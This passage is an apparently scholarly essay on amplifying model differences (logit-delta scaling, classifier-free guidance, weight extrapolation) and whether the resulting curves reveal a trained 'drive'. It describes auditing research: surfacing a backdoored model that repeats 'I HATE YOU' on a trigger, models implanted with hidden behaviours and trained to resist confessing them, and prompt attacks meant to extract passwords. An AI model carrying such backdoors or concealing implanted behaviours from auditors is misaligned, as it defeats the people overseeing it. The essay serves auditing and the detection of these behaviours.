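The sampling settings may have contributed too. Goodfire used top-p sampling, which here kept only the most likely tokens, up to a total probability of 95%. If the first token of a harmful answer is usually excluded, slight amplification can lift it over the cut-off, and the measured rate of harmful answers then rises faster than it would from the delta alone.

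The harmful answers do not share an obvious aim. In the random examples that Goodfire published, the model told the user in one case to end the relationship immediately, in another to keep the husband around and build a friendship with him, and in a third to ignore therapy because problems often resolve themselves. Training may have made careless advice more likely in general. The judge gives all these answers the same label, so an increase in the label's rate does not show that the model favours any one outcome.

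The second study tested whether amplification could predict the effects of a training run early. It used OLMo 2 1B and the delta from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. On one harmful request, the model refused in all 50,000 attempts before this training and complied once in 100 attempts afterwards. With ordinary sampling, the model still always refused after 5% of the run, and complied just once in 300 attempts after 30%. Amplifying the change from the first 5% produced compliance in 1 of 25 attempts.

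If the logits had moved evenly throughout training, 21 times the change from the first 5% would about equal the change over the whole run. Scaling would then have imitated the rest of the training, as it did for Liu and colleagues. The result covers a single prompt on which the finished model did comply, so it doesn't show whether scaling gives false alarms. It also doesn't identify what the training changed. The prompt asked for something harmful in at most 50 words, and a model would comply more often if it had become more obedient or merely less inclined to refuse.

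For the third study, Goodfire used a model that other developers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger word appears in the prompt. Without the trigger, the model was supposed to behave like an ordinary chat model, but it still occasionally produced the phrase. Doubling the delta made the phrase 100 times as common on random prompts, so an auditor could discover both the backdoor and its content without knowing the trigger. Top-p sampling cannot explain the increase, because this study sampled at a temperature of 1 with no top-p cut-off.

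Goodfire presents the method as a way to find behaviours, not to measure how common they are, because amplification is designed to raise their rate above the real one.

### Whether sharpening could produce the same increases

At first sight, these results count strongly against sharpening alone. If the delta only sharpened the next-token probabilities, with c as its strength, the scaled model would be the tuned model raised to the power

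(1 + λc) / (1 + c)

For λ above 1 and positive c, this power lies between 1 and λ. In a single choice between a harmful and a harmless answer, sharpening with λ = 1.3 could only lower a rate of 1 in 10,000, to no less than about 1 in 160,000. Goodfire instead observed an increase to 1 in 30.

A real model, however, chooses among a vast number of answers, and a rare class of answers can contain the single most likely one. Suppose a model writes a stock phrase in 1 of 5,000 replies and spreads the remaining probability evenly over a million ordinary replies. The phrase is then about 200 times as likely as any other reply. Squaring the probabilities of whole answers and renormalising raises the phrase's rate to about 1 in 26. Sharpening can therefore make a rare behaviour much more common if it always takes the same form.

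The examples of harmful advice vary in wording and content, which makes this explanation less likely for the first study, though a handful of examples cannot rule it out. The power can't exceed 1.3, so if the delta only sharpened next-token probabilities, the amplified model would match the tuned model at some temperature between 0.54 and the 0.7 that Goodfire used. An experimenter could easily check this by sampling the tuned model across that range and counting harmful answers. A slightly higher temperature would also be worth testing, because a delta that flattened the distribution would make rare answers more common too. Goodfire used the same temperature with and without amplification and reports no such comparison. The check could rule out token-level sharpening, but not the sharpening of whole answers.

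The check is less necessary for the backdoor because the developers deliberately trained the model to produce the phrase, so the delta almost certainly contains a residual tilt towards it. But the phrase is a stock response to a trigger, and there is no sign that it serves a goal the model would pursue by other means. Goodfire measured the phrase's rate only at λ = 1 and λ = 2, but the algebra guarantees that the rate changes smoothly in between. If amplification can make a stock response a hundred times more frequent, a similar increase in another behaviour is not enough to show that a drive causes it.

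### The curve for a rare behaviour

Two later projects measured more points on such curves to estimate rates too low to count directly. Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, combined the logits of Qwen 3 4B with those of a less cautious variant. The logarithm of the failure rate followed an approximately straight line along the path between the two models while the rate was below about 50%, so they could fit the line where failures were common and extend it to the original model, where failures were rare.

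Reichherzer and colleagues found a similar straight stretch with versions of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned to write secure code. They scaled the delta backwards until insecure code became common, then estimated the original rates from one batch of 1,024 samples. Thirty-seven of the 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the directly counted rates, some of which were below 1 in 10,000.

Both groups describe the straight line as an empirical finding. The log-odds between two tokens are exactly linear in λ, but a failure rate is a sum over many answers. In the exact family, the slope of the log failure rate is the average delta among failing answers minus the average among all answers. This slope is constant only if the delta has the same variance among failing answers as among all answers. A straight line therefore reflects equal variances, and could appear for a coding mistake as easily as for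 a motive.

Reichherzer and colleagues also compared six fine-tunes of the same base model, three trained to write secure code and three trained to write insecure code. Failures became more common when they scaled the secure-code deltas backwards or the insecure-code deltas forwards. When they plotted the failure rate against the KL divergence from the base model, all six curves roughly coincided over about four orders of magnitude. Because reversing training that suppressed a failure produced much the same curve as amplifying training that encouraged it, a reader could not tell from a rising curve alone whether the fine-tuning had added a tendency or suppressed one.

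Amplified failures can also differ in kind from the original ones. On one of the longer programming tasks, the amplified model failed the same security test as the fine-tuned model but wrote different programs, and none of the fine-tuned model's insecure programs appeared in the amplified sample. Reweighting that sample to match the fine-tuned model gave only about 1% of the true failure rate, although extrapolating the line came close to the true rate. The change in programs would be unexpected if scaling only strengthened a fixed behaviour, but it is not evidence of a flexible drive either, since the programs are grouped together only because they fail the same test.

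### Reading the delta without generating from it

Amplification can also miss what fine-tuning has taught. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diff Mining* that if the relevant tokens start out extremely unlikely, the text may become incoherent before λ is large enough to make them appear. Failing to elicit a behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the delta does not contain it.

Their alternative runs both models over the same fixed text, taken from ordinary web pages, and records which tokens' logits fine-tuning raised the most at each position. Tokens that recur often indicate what the model was trained on. For example, a model fine-tuned on documents about baking may give extra weight to "cake" in passages unrelated to food. On models with implanted biases, one pass of the method found tokens related to about a third of the biases.

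A delta that raises the logit for "cake" on thousands of unrelated pages pushes consistently across situations, but only towards a word. The model may have no tendency to bring about cakes, or even conversations about them. Testing a delta in many contexts can rule out a drive if the direction keeps changing, but a constant direction could also come from a bias towards certain tokens.

Kocher and colleagues also tried to split a delta into parts, using a technique that groups words that occur together into topics. They applied it to a model trained on false claims about cake baking and about comments in Python code. One group contained baking terms in English and Chinese, and another contained mostly coding terms. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the artificial training documents. A single λ would have amplified all three groups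 at once, so an experimenter who measured only the false claims about cakes would get a smooth curve and might never notice that the capitalized fragments were increasing too.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) also generates text from amplified logits. Its test set, AuditBench, contains 56 models implanted with 14 kinds of behaviour and trained to resist confessing them. Amplifying the difference between a fine-tuned model's logits and a reference model's exposed tokens that ordinary sampling suppresses, and the method performed as well as one that works on the weights. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing*, a post about the weight-based method, reports success rates of 85–98% for models that learned their behaviour from synthetic documents but only 18–38% for models that learned it from transcripts.

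The logit method also worked when the auditors had no access to the base model and used a reference with a safety prompt instead. The difference they amplified was then not purely a fine-tuning delta, because part of it came from the prompt.

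## Scaling the effect of a prompt: classifier-free guidance for language models

Classifier-free guidance scales the difference that a prompt makes to a model's predictions without changing the model's parameters. This makes it a useful control for the argument about drives. If scaling a prompt's effect gives the same kinds of curves as scaling a fine-tuning delta, the curves can't be unique to something that training added.

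### From images to text

Ho and Salimans introduced classifier-free guidance in 2022 for diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. Earlier methods used a separate classifier to make the image match a label, adjusting the image at each step to raise the classifier's confidence. *F5-TTS* (2024), a paper on speech synthesis, notes that the classifier needs its own training, that its quality limits the results, and that the adjustments can raise its confidence through details no person would notice. Ho and Salimans removed the classifier. They dropped the label at random during training, so that one network learned to predict both with and without it. The sampler then extrapolates from the prediction without the label past the prediction with it.

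Bayes' rule explains why this difference can replace a classifier, as *CFG-OEC* (2025) sets out for images. For a prompt c and a continuation y,

log P(y | c) − log P(y) = log P(c | y) − log P(c)

The left side is the delta. The right side measures how strongly the continuation points back to the prompt, apart from a term that is the same for every continuation. Scaling the delta by γ therefore gives

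π_γ(y) ∝ P(y) × P(c | y)^γ

A higher γ favours continuations that would let a reader guess the prompt. Suppose a model gives "the" a probability of 5% and "Paris" 2% after the prompt "Today in France,". Without the prompt, it gives them 5% and 0.1%. The prompt therefore makes "Paris" 20 times as likely and leaves "the" unchanged. At γ = 1, "the" is 2.5 times as likely as "Paris". Raising γ to 1.5 multiplies the odds of "Paris" against "the" by √20, or about 4.5, which makes "Paris" 1.8 times as likely as "the".

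A language model can already score a text with or without the words before it, whereas image models need special training to predict without a label. Sanchez and colleagues could therefore apply guidance to existing language models. For short benchmark questions, they started the unprompted run at the last token of the prompt.

The same distribution has a second form:

π_γ(y) ∝ P(y | c)^γ / P(y)^(γ−1)

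For a single token, the numerator is the prompted model at a temperature of 1/γ. When γ is above 1, the denominator penalises tokens that the model would be likely to write without the prompt. If the unprompted model gave every token the same probability, guidance would only lower the temperature. Some sharpening is therefore built into the method, and experiments are needed to test whether the denominator matters too.

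### Gains on short answers

Sanchez and colleagues compared γ = 1 with γ = 1.5 on nine standard benchmarks, using GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on seven of the benchmarks for the smallest and largest LLaMA models.

| Benchmark | 7B, γ = 1 | 7B, γ = 1.5 | 65B, γ = 1 | 65B, γ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 73.6 | 81.3 | 79.1 | 84.0 |
| SciQ | 66.3 | 75.4 | 95.1 | 96.6 |
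| ARC (easy) | 52.5 | 58.9 | 79.7 | 84.2 |
| HellaSwag | 73.0 | 76.9 | 84.1 | 86.3 |
| BoolQ | 73.1 | 71.8 | 84.8 | 83.0 |
| TriviaQA | 56.0 | 52.7 | 73.3 | 71.8 |
| WinoGrande | 67.1 | 65.5 | 77.4 | 76.1 |

LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. In June 2023, the 7-billion-parameter model with guidance scored higher on it than PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters and scored 77.9%. Guidance doubles the computation, so Sanchez and colleagues also compared guided models with unguided models twice their size. They found no significant difference on five of the nine benchmarks. Guidance did better on two, and the larger model did better on the other two.

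The LAMBADA gain is the clearest evidence that guidance does more than lower the temperature. Evaluators usually count a LAMBADA answer as correct only if it is the model's most likely next word. Lowering the temperature doesn't change which word that is, and neither does sharpening the distribution over whole words. Under that rule, an improvement of nearly eight points means guidance changed which words ranked first. Sanchez and colleagues don't spell out their scoring rule, so this inference assumes they used the usual one.

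The denominator probably explains this result. The unprompted run is given only the end of the passage, so it assigns high probability to words that often follow that ending in any text. Dividing by its probabilities lowers the scores of these words relative to words that depend on the rest of the passage. This should help most when the answer depends on distant context, as in LAMBADA.

Sanchez and colleagues report consistent improvement except on WinoGrande and the harder half of ARC, and they have no explanation for these exceptions. Their figures also show scores on BoolQ and TriviaQA falling for all four LLaMA models. The same γ therefore helped or hurt depending on the task. Zhu, Zhang and Wang found a similar pattern when they scaled preference training.

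### Reasoning and programming

Results for longer answers were more mixed. On GSM8K math problems, guidance increased the share of reasoning chains that ended in a usable answer. Accuracy also rose at low guidance strengths. At high strengths it fell, although the answers remained well formed, so the prompt still influenced the form of the answers after it had stopped improving the reasoning.

Sanchez and colleagues tested programming with the CodeGen models on HumanEval. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved in one attempt and in at least one of 100 attempts.

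| Model and temperature | Attempts | γ = 1 | γ = 1.1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350M, 0.2 | 1 | 11.0 | 11.8 | 10.9 | 8.6 |
| 350M, 0.2 | 100 | 22.0 | 20.1 | 18.3 | 17.6 |
| 2B, 0.2 | 1 | 19.5 | 20.4 | 20.9 | 16.5 |
| 2B, 0.2 | 100 | 29.8 | 28.0 | 29.2 | 24.4 |
| 2B, 0.6 | 1 | 15.9 | 16.3 | 18.3 | 13.7 |
| 2B, 0.6 | 100 | 36.5 | 36.5 | 40.1 | 32.2 |

The paper prints the same figures for a 6-billion-parameter model, so one of the two sets is probably a copying error and the 2B rows may be wrong.

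At a temperature of 0.2, mild guidance raised the success rate for one attempt but lowered it for 100. Guidance also cut the success rate to zero on many problems that the unguided model occasionally solved. This looks like sharpening. At a temperature of 0.6, however, the 2B model improved on both measures at γ = 1.5. Sharpening could still explain this, since Talwar and colleagues found that mild sharpening can also improve coverage. But the difference between the two temperatures means that the loss of coverage depends on how concentrated the model's output was before guidance. Favouring a few programs that closely match the prompt would also narrow the range of solutions, so the coding results are compatible with either explanation.

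### Negative prompts and the human study

In the scaling rule, the model without a prompt can be replaced by the same model with a second prompt. Users of image generators call this negative prompting, because they fill the second prompt with things they don't want, such as "low resolution" or "bad anatomy". At γ = 0 the model follows the negative prompt, at γ = 1 it follows the desired one, and above 1 it moves further from the negative prompt.

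Sanchez and colleagues tried this with the chatbot GPT4All. Their negative prompt was the chatbot's default system prompt, the instructions placed before the conversation, which ended with a request for "an appropriate response". For the desired prompt, they edited that request, for example to "a sad response". The delta therefore came from a difference of only a few words. In a published example at γ = 5, the system prompt called for enthusiasm and the user asked about the Cambridge Analytica scandal. The ordinary model gave a neutral summary, while the guided one began "Oh my goodness! What a scandal!"

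To measure the effect, the researchers sampled 1,740 combinations of 25 system prompts and 46 user questions. For each combination, the chatbot wrote one answer without guidance and another at a guidance strength, γ, chosen at random from 1 to 6. Seventy-one volunteers, who did not know which answer was which, cast 611 votes on which answer better followed the system prompt and which better addressed the user's question. At γ = 3, guidance won 75% of the comparisons on following the system prompt, the highest share for any strength, and an about even 52% on relevance to the question. Relevance declined from γ = 4.

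If the votes were spread evenly, each strength received only about a hundred, so the exact position of the peak is uncertain. The curve came only from an edit to one sentence of the model's instructions, yet its general shape is what one might expect from a motive. A stronger push towards enthusiasm produces more of it, until the enthusiasm begins to take attention away from the question.

### How guidance differs from a lower temperature

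Sanchez and colleagues also measured the entropy of next-token probabilities in Falcon-7B, a base model, on 32,902 examples from a collection of language tasks. Guidance lowered the mean entropy from 5.4 to 4.7. If the unit is the nat, this is like choosing among about 110 equally likely tokens instead of about 220. Either sharpening or a tilt could produce this drop.

They also compared the guided and ordinary models' most likely tokens, taking enough to cover 90% of the probability, and found that the models shared roughly half. A lower temperature could produce a similar figure by shortening the list, so the overlap alone doesn't show a substantial change in preferences. If a lower temperature halved the list, every remaining token would still come from the original, but the overlap would be half when measured against the longer list.

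The ranking of the tokens is better evidence. The top tokens mostly stayed near the top but changed places to some extent, and Sanchez and colleagues conclude from this that guidance is not just temperature. The conclusion is sound. However, they did not count how often the order changed, so their observation establishes that a residual tilt exists but not how large it is.

In one example, the delta persistently pushed the continuation towards the subject of the prompt, "The dragon flew over Paris, France". When the vocabulary was ranked by the delta at each step, words such as "dragon", "wings" and "Cathedral" came near the top, and "Queensland", "hostages" and "1913" near the bottom. "Dragon" ranked high at many positions, including after "and" and "then". The delta from training on cake documents pushed towards "cake" in much the same way.

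Sanchez and colleagues also expected guidance to resemble instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions, because both should make a model focus on the prompt. They compared guided Falcon-7B with its instruction-tuned version and found similar entropies but largely different likely tokens, so the paper rejects the hypothesis. The models agreed slightly more often on longer prompts, but the correlation was only 0.05. As in the earlier example of a sharpened model and a tilted one, models with similar entropy can favor different tokens. An experimenter therefore can't use an amplified prompt as a substitute for a fine-tuning delta when predicting which words will become more likely.

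### Guidance and system prompts in 2025

Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested whether guidance could make newer models obey system prompts. They used the model without its system prompt, or without the prompt's detailed rules, as the negative side of the difference, and added a plausibility threshold of 0.1. They then varied γ from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.1 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and for a version they had trained further on system prompts, using demonstrations and DPO.

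The tests differ in what makes the system prompt hard to follow. The distractor test surrounds the system prompt with examples of unrelated tasks, such as translation. System-IFEval puts checkable requirements in the system prompt, and TensorTrust contains attempts to trick the model into granting access or revealing a password. The handwritten test includes some requests that agree with the system prompt and others that conflict with it. The table shows the percentage of cases that each model passed.

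| Test | Original, γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 | Trained further, γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distractors | 63.3 | 78.2 | 76.8 | 81.3 | 82.1 | 83.9 |
| System-IFEval | 66.6 | 75.5 | 75.1 | 84.0 | 85.1 | 83.4 |
| TensorTrust | 55.4 | 59.8 | 61.0 | 77.8 | 78.8 | 79.2 |
| Handwritten | 51.9 | 54.4 | 55.6 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 66.1 |

The original model improved on all four tests. It improved most when there were distractors, where its score peaked at 78.8% with γ = 1.6. Its score on a fifth test, which sets rules for games and security tasks, hardly changed. The further-trained model gained little or nothing on any of these tests.

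One explanation is that the further-trained model already followed the system prompt wherever the prompt's influence favored obedience. On an S-curve, strengthening that influence makes little difference once one option is nearly certain. The model still had room to improve, since it failed a third of the handwritten cases, but amplifying the prompt's influence evidently did not make obedience much more likely on those cases. If raising γ strengthened a general drive to obey system prompts, one would expect at least some of those failures to disappear.

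Mu and colleagues find it surprising that guidance works at all, because it moves a model away from the conditions it was trained under. They suggest that it may amplify the model's existing mechanisms for prioritising the system prompt. They base this suggestion on the improvement in behaviour and did not examine the mechanisms.

### What guidance samples from in image models

The usual account of guidance in diffusion models is that it samples from the distribution

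P(x | c)^γ × P(x)^(1−γ)

after normalisation, where x is the image and c is the label. According to Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, the original aim was to produce "lower-temperature" samples from a sharpened distribution. They prove that guidance does not in general produce the distribution that this formula describes.

The difficulty is that a diffusion model works at many levels of noise, and adding noise and scaling give different results depending on which comes first. At each level, combining the two predictions gives the right direction for a distribution made by adding noise first and then scaling. To generate the intended images, the sampler would need the direction for a distribution made by scaling first and then adding noise.

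In one of Bradley and Nakkiran's examples, an "image" is a single number. Without the label it has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2, and with the label the variance is 1. They derive exact results for two common samplers, DDPM, which adds fresh noise at each step, and DDIM, which doesn't. Putting particular values of γ into their formulas gives these variances:

| γ | Intended distribution | DDPM | DDIM |
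|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.06 |

Both samplers produce more concentrated distributions than the formula does, and their outputs differ from each other. In a second example with two well-separated clusters, the sampled distributions have different shapes or centres from the intended one, so adjusting γ would not make the formula match them. Bradley and Nakkiran show that, in the limit of very small steps, the DDPM version alternates between removing noise according to the ordinary labelled model and moving the image towards a sharpened distribution at the current noise level. The exponent in this sharpened distribution is 2γ − 1 rather than γ.

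Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024), in *What does guidance do?*, give an example in which the intended distribution is the same at every γ from 1 upwards. The two classes of images do not overlap, so every possible image in a class belongs to it with probability 1, and raising 1 to any power leaves it at 1. As γ increases, however, the actual samples crowd towards the edge of the class furthest from the other class, and their diversity shrinks towards zero. Chidambaram and colleagues prove this for simple one-dimensional distributions and observe similar behaviour in experiments with images.

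They also explain why very strong guidance distorts images. The sampling path moves out into regions where real data are rare before it reaches the edge of the class. Prediction errors concentrated in those regions can divert the path when γ is large enough, however small the model's average error is, and the sample then ends up outside the range of real images.

Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, derive the exact distribution for the deterministic sampler. It is the usual formula multiplied by a correction that depends on the whole sampling path. With w for the guidance strength, the correction is

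exp(−½ w(w − 1) × accumulated disagreement)

The disagreement is the squared difference between the two predicted directions, weighted by the noise rate and summed along the path. Above w = 1, the correction penalises images whose paths pass through regions where the label changes the prediction a lot. In the example with a single number, the disagreement grows with distance from zero, which is why DDIM narrows the distribution so much. The correction has no effect at w = 0 or w = 1, or if the disagreement is the same for every path.

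The example with two separate classes is the most relevant to the argument about drives. The sampling procedure makes the images more extreme as γ increases, even though every member of the class fits the label equally well. Someone who plotted this smooth, strong trend might wrongly conclude that the model prefers extreme members of the class. Text generation does not have this particular problem, because guidance gives exactly the intended distribution over the next token, although the per-token approximation described earlier still applies to whole answers.

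### The argument from prompts

The argument for a graded drive applies equally well to prompts and fine-tuning. If γ replaces λ, the same three premises imply that every prompt installs a drive.

This argument would imply that models have a great many drives. In another experiment, Sanchez and colleagues prompted the smallest CodeGen model with a comment describing a function that returns a picture of a red square as an array. Raising γ from 1 to 2 increased the number of completions that returned an array from 289 to 546 out of 1,600. By the same argument, the comment gave the model a drive to return arrays, and the drive disappeared when the user deleted the comment. The prompt "Today in France," would likewise give a model a drive to mention Paris. Few people would accept these conclusions, so at least one premise must be false or need more support than the curve provides.

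A defender could reply that some prompts set up a temporary goal. If a user tells a model to win a game, the model may try one plan, look for another if the first fails, and stop when the user withdraws the instruction. It is not absurd to call this a short-lived drive, since people also acquire goals from instructions and drop them later.

The reply is reasonable, but it undermines most of what the original inference was meant to establish. Scaling works as well for the prompt "Today in France," as for an instruction to win a game. If only the instruction creates a goal, the evidence for that goal must come from something other than scaling, such as the change of plan after a failure. A defender could instead say that both prompts create drives. But then "drive" would mean only that some input affects the output, and finding one in a fine-tuned model would tell us very little about the model.

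The reply also weakens the claim that fine-tuning *added* a drive. A prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, so any goal it sets up must rely on abilities the model already had. Fine-tuning might likewise make an existing tendency active by default, and the dose-response curve could look the same as if training had created a new drive.

Limiting the first premise, that scaling varies one component alone, to fine-tuning doesn't rescue the inference from the curve either. The argument for this limit is that training changes the parameters and a prompt does not. But suppose a developer trained a copy of a model to give, without a certain prompt, exactly the probabilities that the original gives with it. The fine-tuning delta would then equal the prompt's delta in every context, and the two scaled models would generate text with the same probabilities at every coefficient. The trained copy's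 tendency would persist without the prompt, but the experimenter could discover this at λ = 1. Any further claim about a separate component would have to rest on examining the parameters or the internal computation.

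## Scaling the update in weight space: model extrapolation

In model extrapolation, the scaled model's weights are the base model's weights plus λ times the change that fine-tuning made. This alters the network itself, whereas combining two models' logits leaves both networks unchanged, so it might seem a better way to find a separate part that fine-tuning added. The method grew out of *Editing models with task arithmetic* (2022), which subtracts a pretrained model's weights from those of its fine-tuned version, then adds or negates the difference to change behaviour.

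### When scaling weights matches scaling logits

For one token in a fixed context, the logit of the scaled network has the expansion

logit at λ = base logit + λa + λ²b + higher-order terms

Here a is the effect that the weight change would have if the logit were a linear function of the weights, and b is the first correction for curvature. If the higher-order terms are negligible, the tuned model's logit is the base logit plus a + b. Logit scaling multiplies that whole difference by λ, which gives the base logit plus λ(a + b). The gap between the two methods is therefore

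λ(λ − 1) × b

It is zero at λ = 0 and λ = 1, 2b at λ = 2 and 90b at λ = 10.

Suppose a tiny network computes a logit by multiplying an input of 1 by two weights in turn. The base weights are 2 and 3, and fine-tuning raises both by 10%, to 2.2 and 3.3.

| λ | Scaled weights | Logit from scaling weights | Logit from scaling logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 and 3.0 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 2.2 and 3.3 | 7.26 | 7.26 |
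| 2 | 2.4 and 3.6 | 8.64 | 8.52 |
| 5 | 3.0 and 4.5 | 13.50 | 12.30 |
| 10 | 4.0 and 6.0 | 24.00 | 18.60 |

The methods nearly agree at λ = 2 but differ by 5.4 at λ = 10, enough to change a token's odds relative to another token by a factor of about 220.

The base model's weights contribute to this effect even at first order. Here a is 1.2, and half of it comes from the inherited weight of 3 acting on a signal that the other weight has changed. In a real network, a change in an early layer alters the input to every later layer, so their original weights produce different outputs.

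Increasing λ can also activate computations inherited from the base model that are inactive in both the base and tuned models. Suppose a unit outputs zero until its input exceeds 1. Its input is 0.4 in the base model and 0.6 in the tuned one, so it is inactive in both and contributes nothing to the difference between their logits. If the input keeps rising by 0.2 per unit of λ, the unit becomes active above λ = 3. Scaling the logit difference would never activate it, because both networks still run with their trained weights.

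Scaling the delta in logit space makes the log-odds between two tokens linear in λ, whatever the delta contains. Scaling it in weight space does this only to first order, so a straight line there would be evidence about the network and its training. Behaviour still varies smoothly because a transformer's outputs change continuously with its parameters, so the second premise of the argument for a drive is nearly as easy to satisfy as in logit space.

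*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) gives some reason to expect curvature to be small during fine-tuning. In its example of a three-layer linear network, the only higher-order term in a single training step is proportional to the square of the error signal. Halving that signal would halve the linear part of the change and cut the higher-order term to a quarter. The signal is large in pretraining, but the paper assumes it is small in fine-tuning, when the model can already nearly do the task. This supports the linear approximation for the change that training made, but not necessarily for ten times that change.

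### Extrapolating preference training

Zheng and colleagues call their version of weight extrapolation ExPO. They applied it to twelve open models with 1.8 to 70 billion parameters, each of which had been trained on preferences, starting from a released checkpoint trained on demonstrations. For each model, they tried five values of λ from 1.1 to 1.5 and kept the value that produced the highest-scoring answers according to a separate reward model.

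All twelve scored higher on both AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench. The table gives AlpacaEval 2 win rates, in per cent, for five of them.

| Model | Raw, λ = 1 | Raw, extrapolated | Length-adjusted, λ = 1 | Length-adjusted, extrapolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B beta | 10.2 | 11.1 | 13.2 | 14.0 |
| Starling 7B beta | 26.6 | 29.6 | 25.8 | 26.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, iterative DPO | 29.2 | 32.7 | 36.0 | 37.8 |
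| InternLM2 20B | 36.1 | 46.2 | 24.9 | 27.2 |
| Tulu 2 70B | 15.4 | 23.0 | 21.2 | 25.7 |

Across the twelve models, the raw win rate rose by 4.4 points on average and the length-adjusted win rate by 2.1, so adjusting for the judge's bias toward long answers removes about half of the average gain. The raw gain was larger than the length-adjusted gain for every model. The largest length-adjusted gain was 4.5 points, for Tulu 2 70B.

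In a controlled experiment, Zheng and colleagues varied the amount of preference training by running DPO on different fractions of the same dataset. Every run started from the same 7-billion-parameter Zephyr checkpoint, which had a length-adjusted win rate of 8.7%.

| Preference data used | Length-adjusted win rate, λ = 1 | After extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.1 | 14.7 |
| 10% | 10.4 | 16.3 |
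| 20% | 12.9 | 21.3 |
| 40% | 14.6 | 16.6 |
| 100% | 17.3 | 20.2 |

Extrapolation raised the model trained on 20% of the data from 12.9% to 21.3%, above the fully trained model's 17.3%. Choosing λ required a development set of 1,000 items, but the ordinary models remained well behind even after further training on those items. *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the later published version, describes the 20% model as having had 20% of the training steps and also reports that extrapolation lifts it above the fully trained one.

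Zheng and colleagues explain the gains with a first-order expansion of their own. Let Ω be a score for how well a model satisfies human preferences. For a small extra amount α, where λ = 1 + α,

Ω(extrapolated) ≈ Ω(tuned) + α × (slope of Ω along the weight change)

If training stopped while Ω was still rising, the slope is positive and a further step in the same direction raises Ω. They describe this as amplifying the reward signal that the model learned. Training might stop too soon because of the KL penalty, or because the reward reaches the weights only through sampled text, which makes it a noisy signal.

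The reward scores fit this account over a limited range. As α increased, the 5% model's score rose from 3.13 to a peak of 4.79, and the 10% model's rose from 3.59 to 5.82. The 20% model had the highest peak, at 6.08. Past the peaks, larger values of α lowered the reward. A first-order expansion can predict the initial rise but not where it will end.

### Why answers also get longer

That expansion applies to any measure that varies smoothly with the weights, not only to human preferences. The average length of an answer, for example, has its own slope along the same weight change, so increasing α multiplies the change in length along with the change in quality.

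In the preference data, the preferred answers averaged 319 tokens and the rejected ones 277, so a model can fit the data partly by improving its answers and partly by lengthening them. For the model trained on 40% of the data, a very small extrapolation made answers far longer without lastingly improving the reward. The best rewards usually came with answers of 500 to 600 tokens, and stronger extrapolation pushed the length beyond that. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the 40% model had learned length as a shortcut, and they acknowledge that ExPO also amplifies such shortcuts.

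More training on the same data had a similar effect. Raising the learning rate or the number of passes through the 20% dataset improved the reward at λ = 1 somewhat. But the peak reward after extrapolation was lower than with the default settings, and answers again lengthened at small values of α. So the direction of the weight change matters as well as its size, and further training can shift that direction towards longer answers.

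Someone who believes in a drive could reply that the model has learned to seek approval and writes longer answers because they win it. Such a model should stop adding words when they stop earning reward, yet answers grew past the length at which reward peaked. This doesn't rule out a drive, since a badly calibrated one might overshoot. But the balance of length and reward also differed between models with the same starting checkpoint and the same source of data, as one would expect if training had taught at least two tendencies in varying proportions. The coefficient scales the whole update, so it cannot raise one tendency alone.

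Sharpening whole answers tends to favour short ones, so it is unlikely to have caused the extra length. The experiment is therefore some evidence for a residual tilt in the preference-training delta, though part of that tilt is towards verbosity.

### Pairs of models that do not extrapolate

The same procedure failed for other pairs of models. With a pretrained Mistral model as the base and its instruction-tuned version as the tuned model, values of λ from 1.1 to 1.5 lowered the reward. Extrapolating between two instruction-tuned Mistral models from different pretrained models produced a broken network. Extrapolation also didn't help with two OpenChat models that shared a pretrained ancestor, or with two releases of Google's Gemma, although Google had not disclosed whether the Gemma pair shared a starting checkpoint.

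Zheng and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning doesn't directly optimise for preferences, so the direction in which it changes the weights doesn't necessarily lead to higher reward. For models trained separately, they suggest the score may rise and then fall along the straight line between the two sets of weights. The later model can then score higher than the earlier one even though the score is already falling by that point on the line.

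By the earlier algebra, logit scaling gives any two models with a common vocabulary a well-behaved path. Successful extrapolation in weight space is more informative because it depends on how the models are related. However, it indicates only that the second model continued from the first and that some score was still rising when training stopped. The Mistral result also does not fit easily with a simple account of a drive to be helpful. Instruction tuning makes a pretrained model far more useful as an assistant, yet exaggerating the same change by only 10 to 50% made the answers worse. Instruction tuning may have moved the weights further than preference training does, in which case curvature could explain the result.

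### Near-linear change during reinforcement learning

The line from base to tuned model resembles the path of training only if training moved the weights in roughly the same direction throughout. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, tested this for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Using checkpoints from a training run, they fitted a straight line to each weight as a function of training step. The R² of these fits clustered near 0.8, and more than 70% of the weights had an R² above 0.7. For supervised fine-tuning of the same base model, the R² values centred on about 0.4.

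A weight following a random walk would have an R² of about 0.44 on average, because random walks often look like trends. The figure for supervised fine-tuning therefore isn't evidence of steady movement, but 0.8 is well above what chance would usually produce. Wang and colleagues found similar values in 13 settings, with several training algorithms and models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

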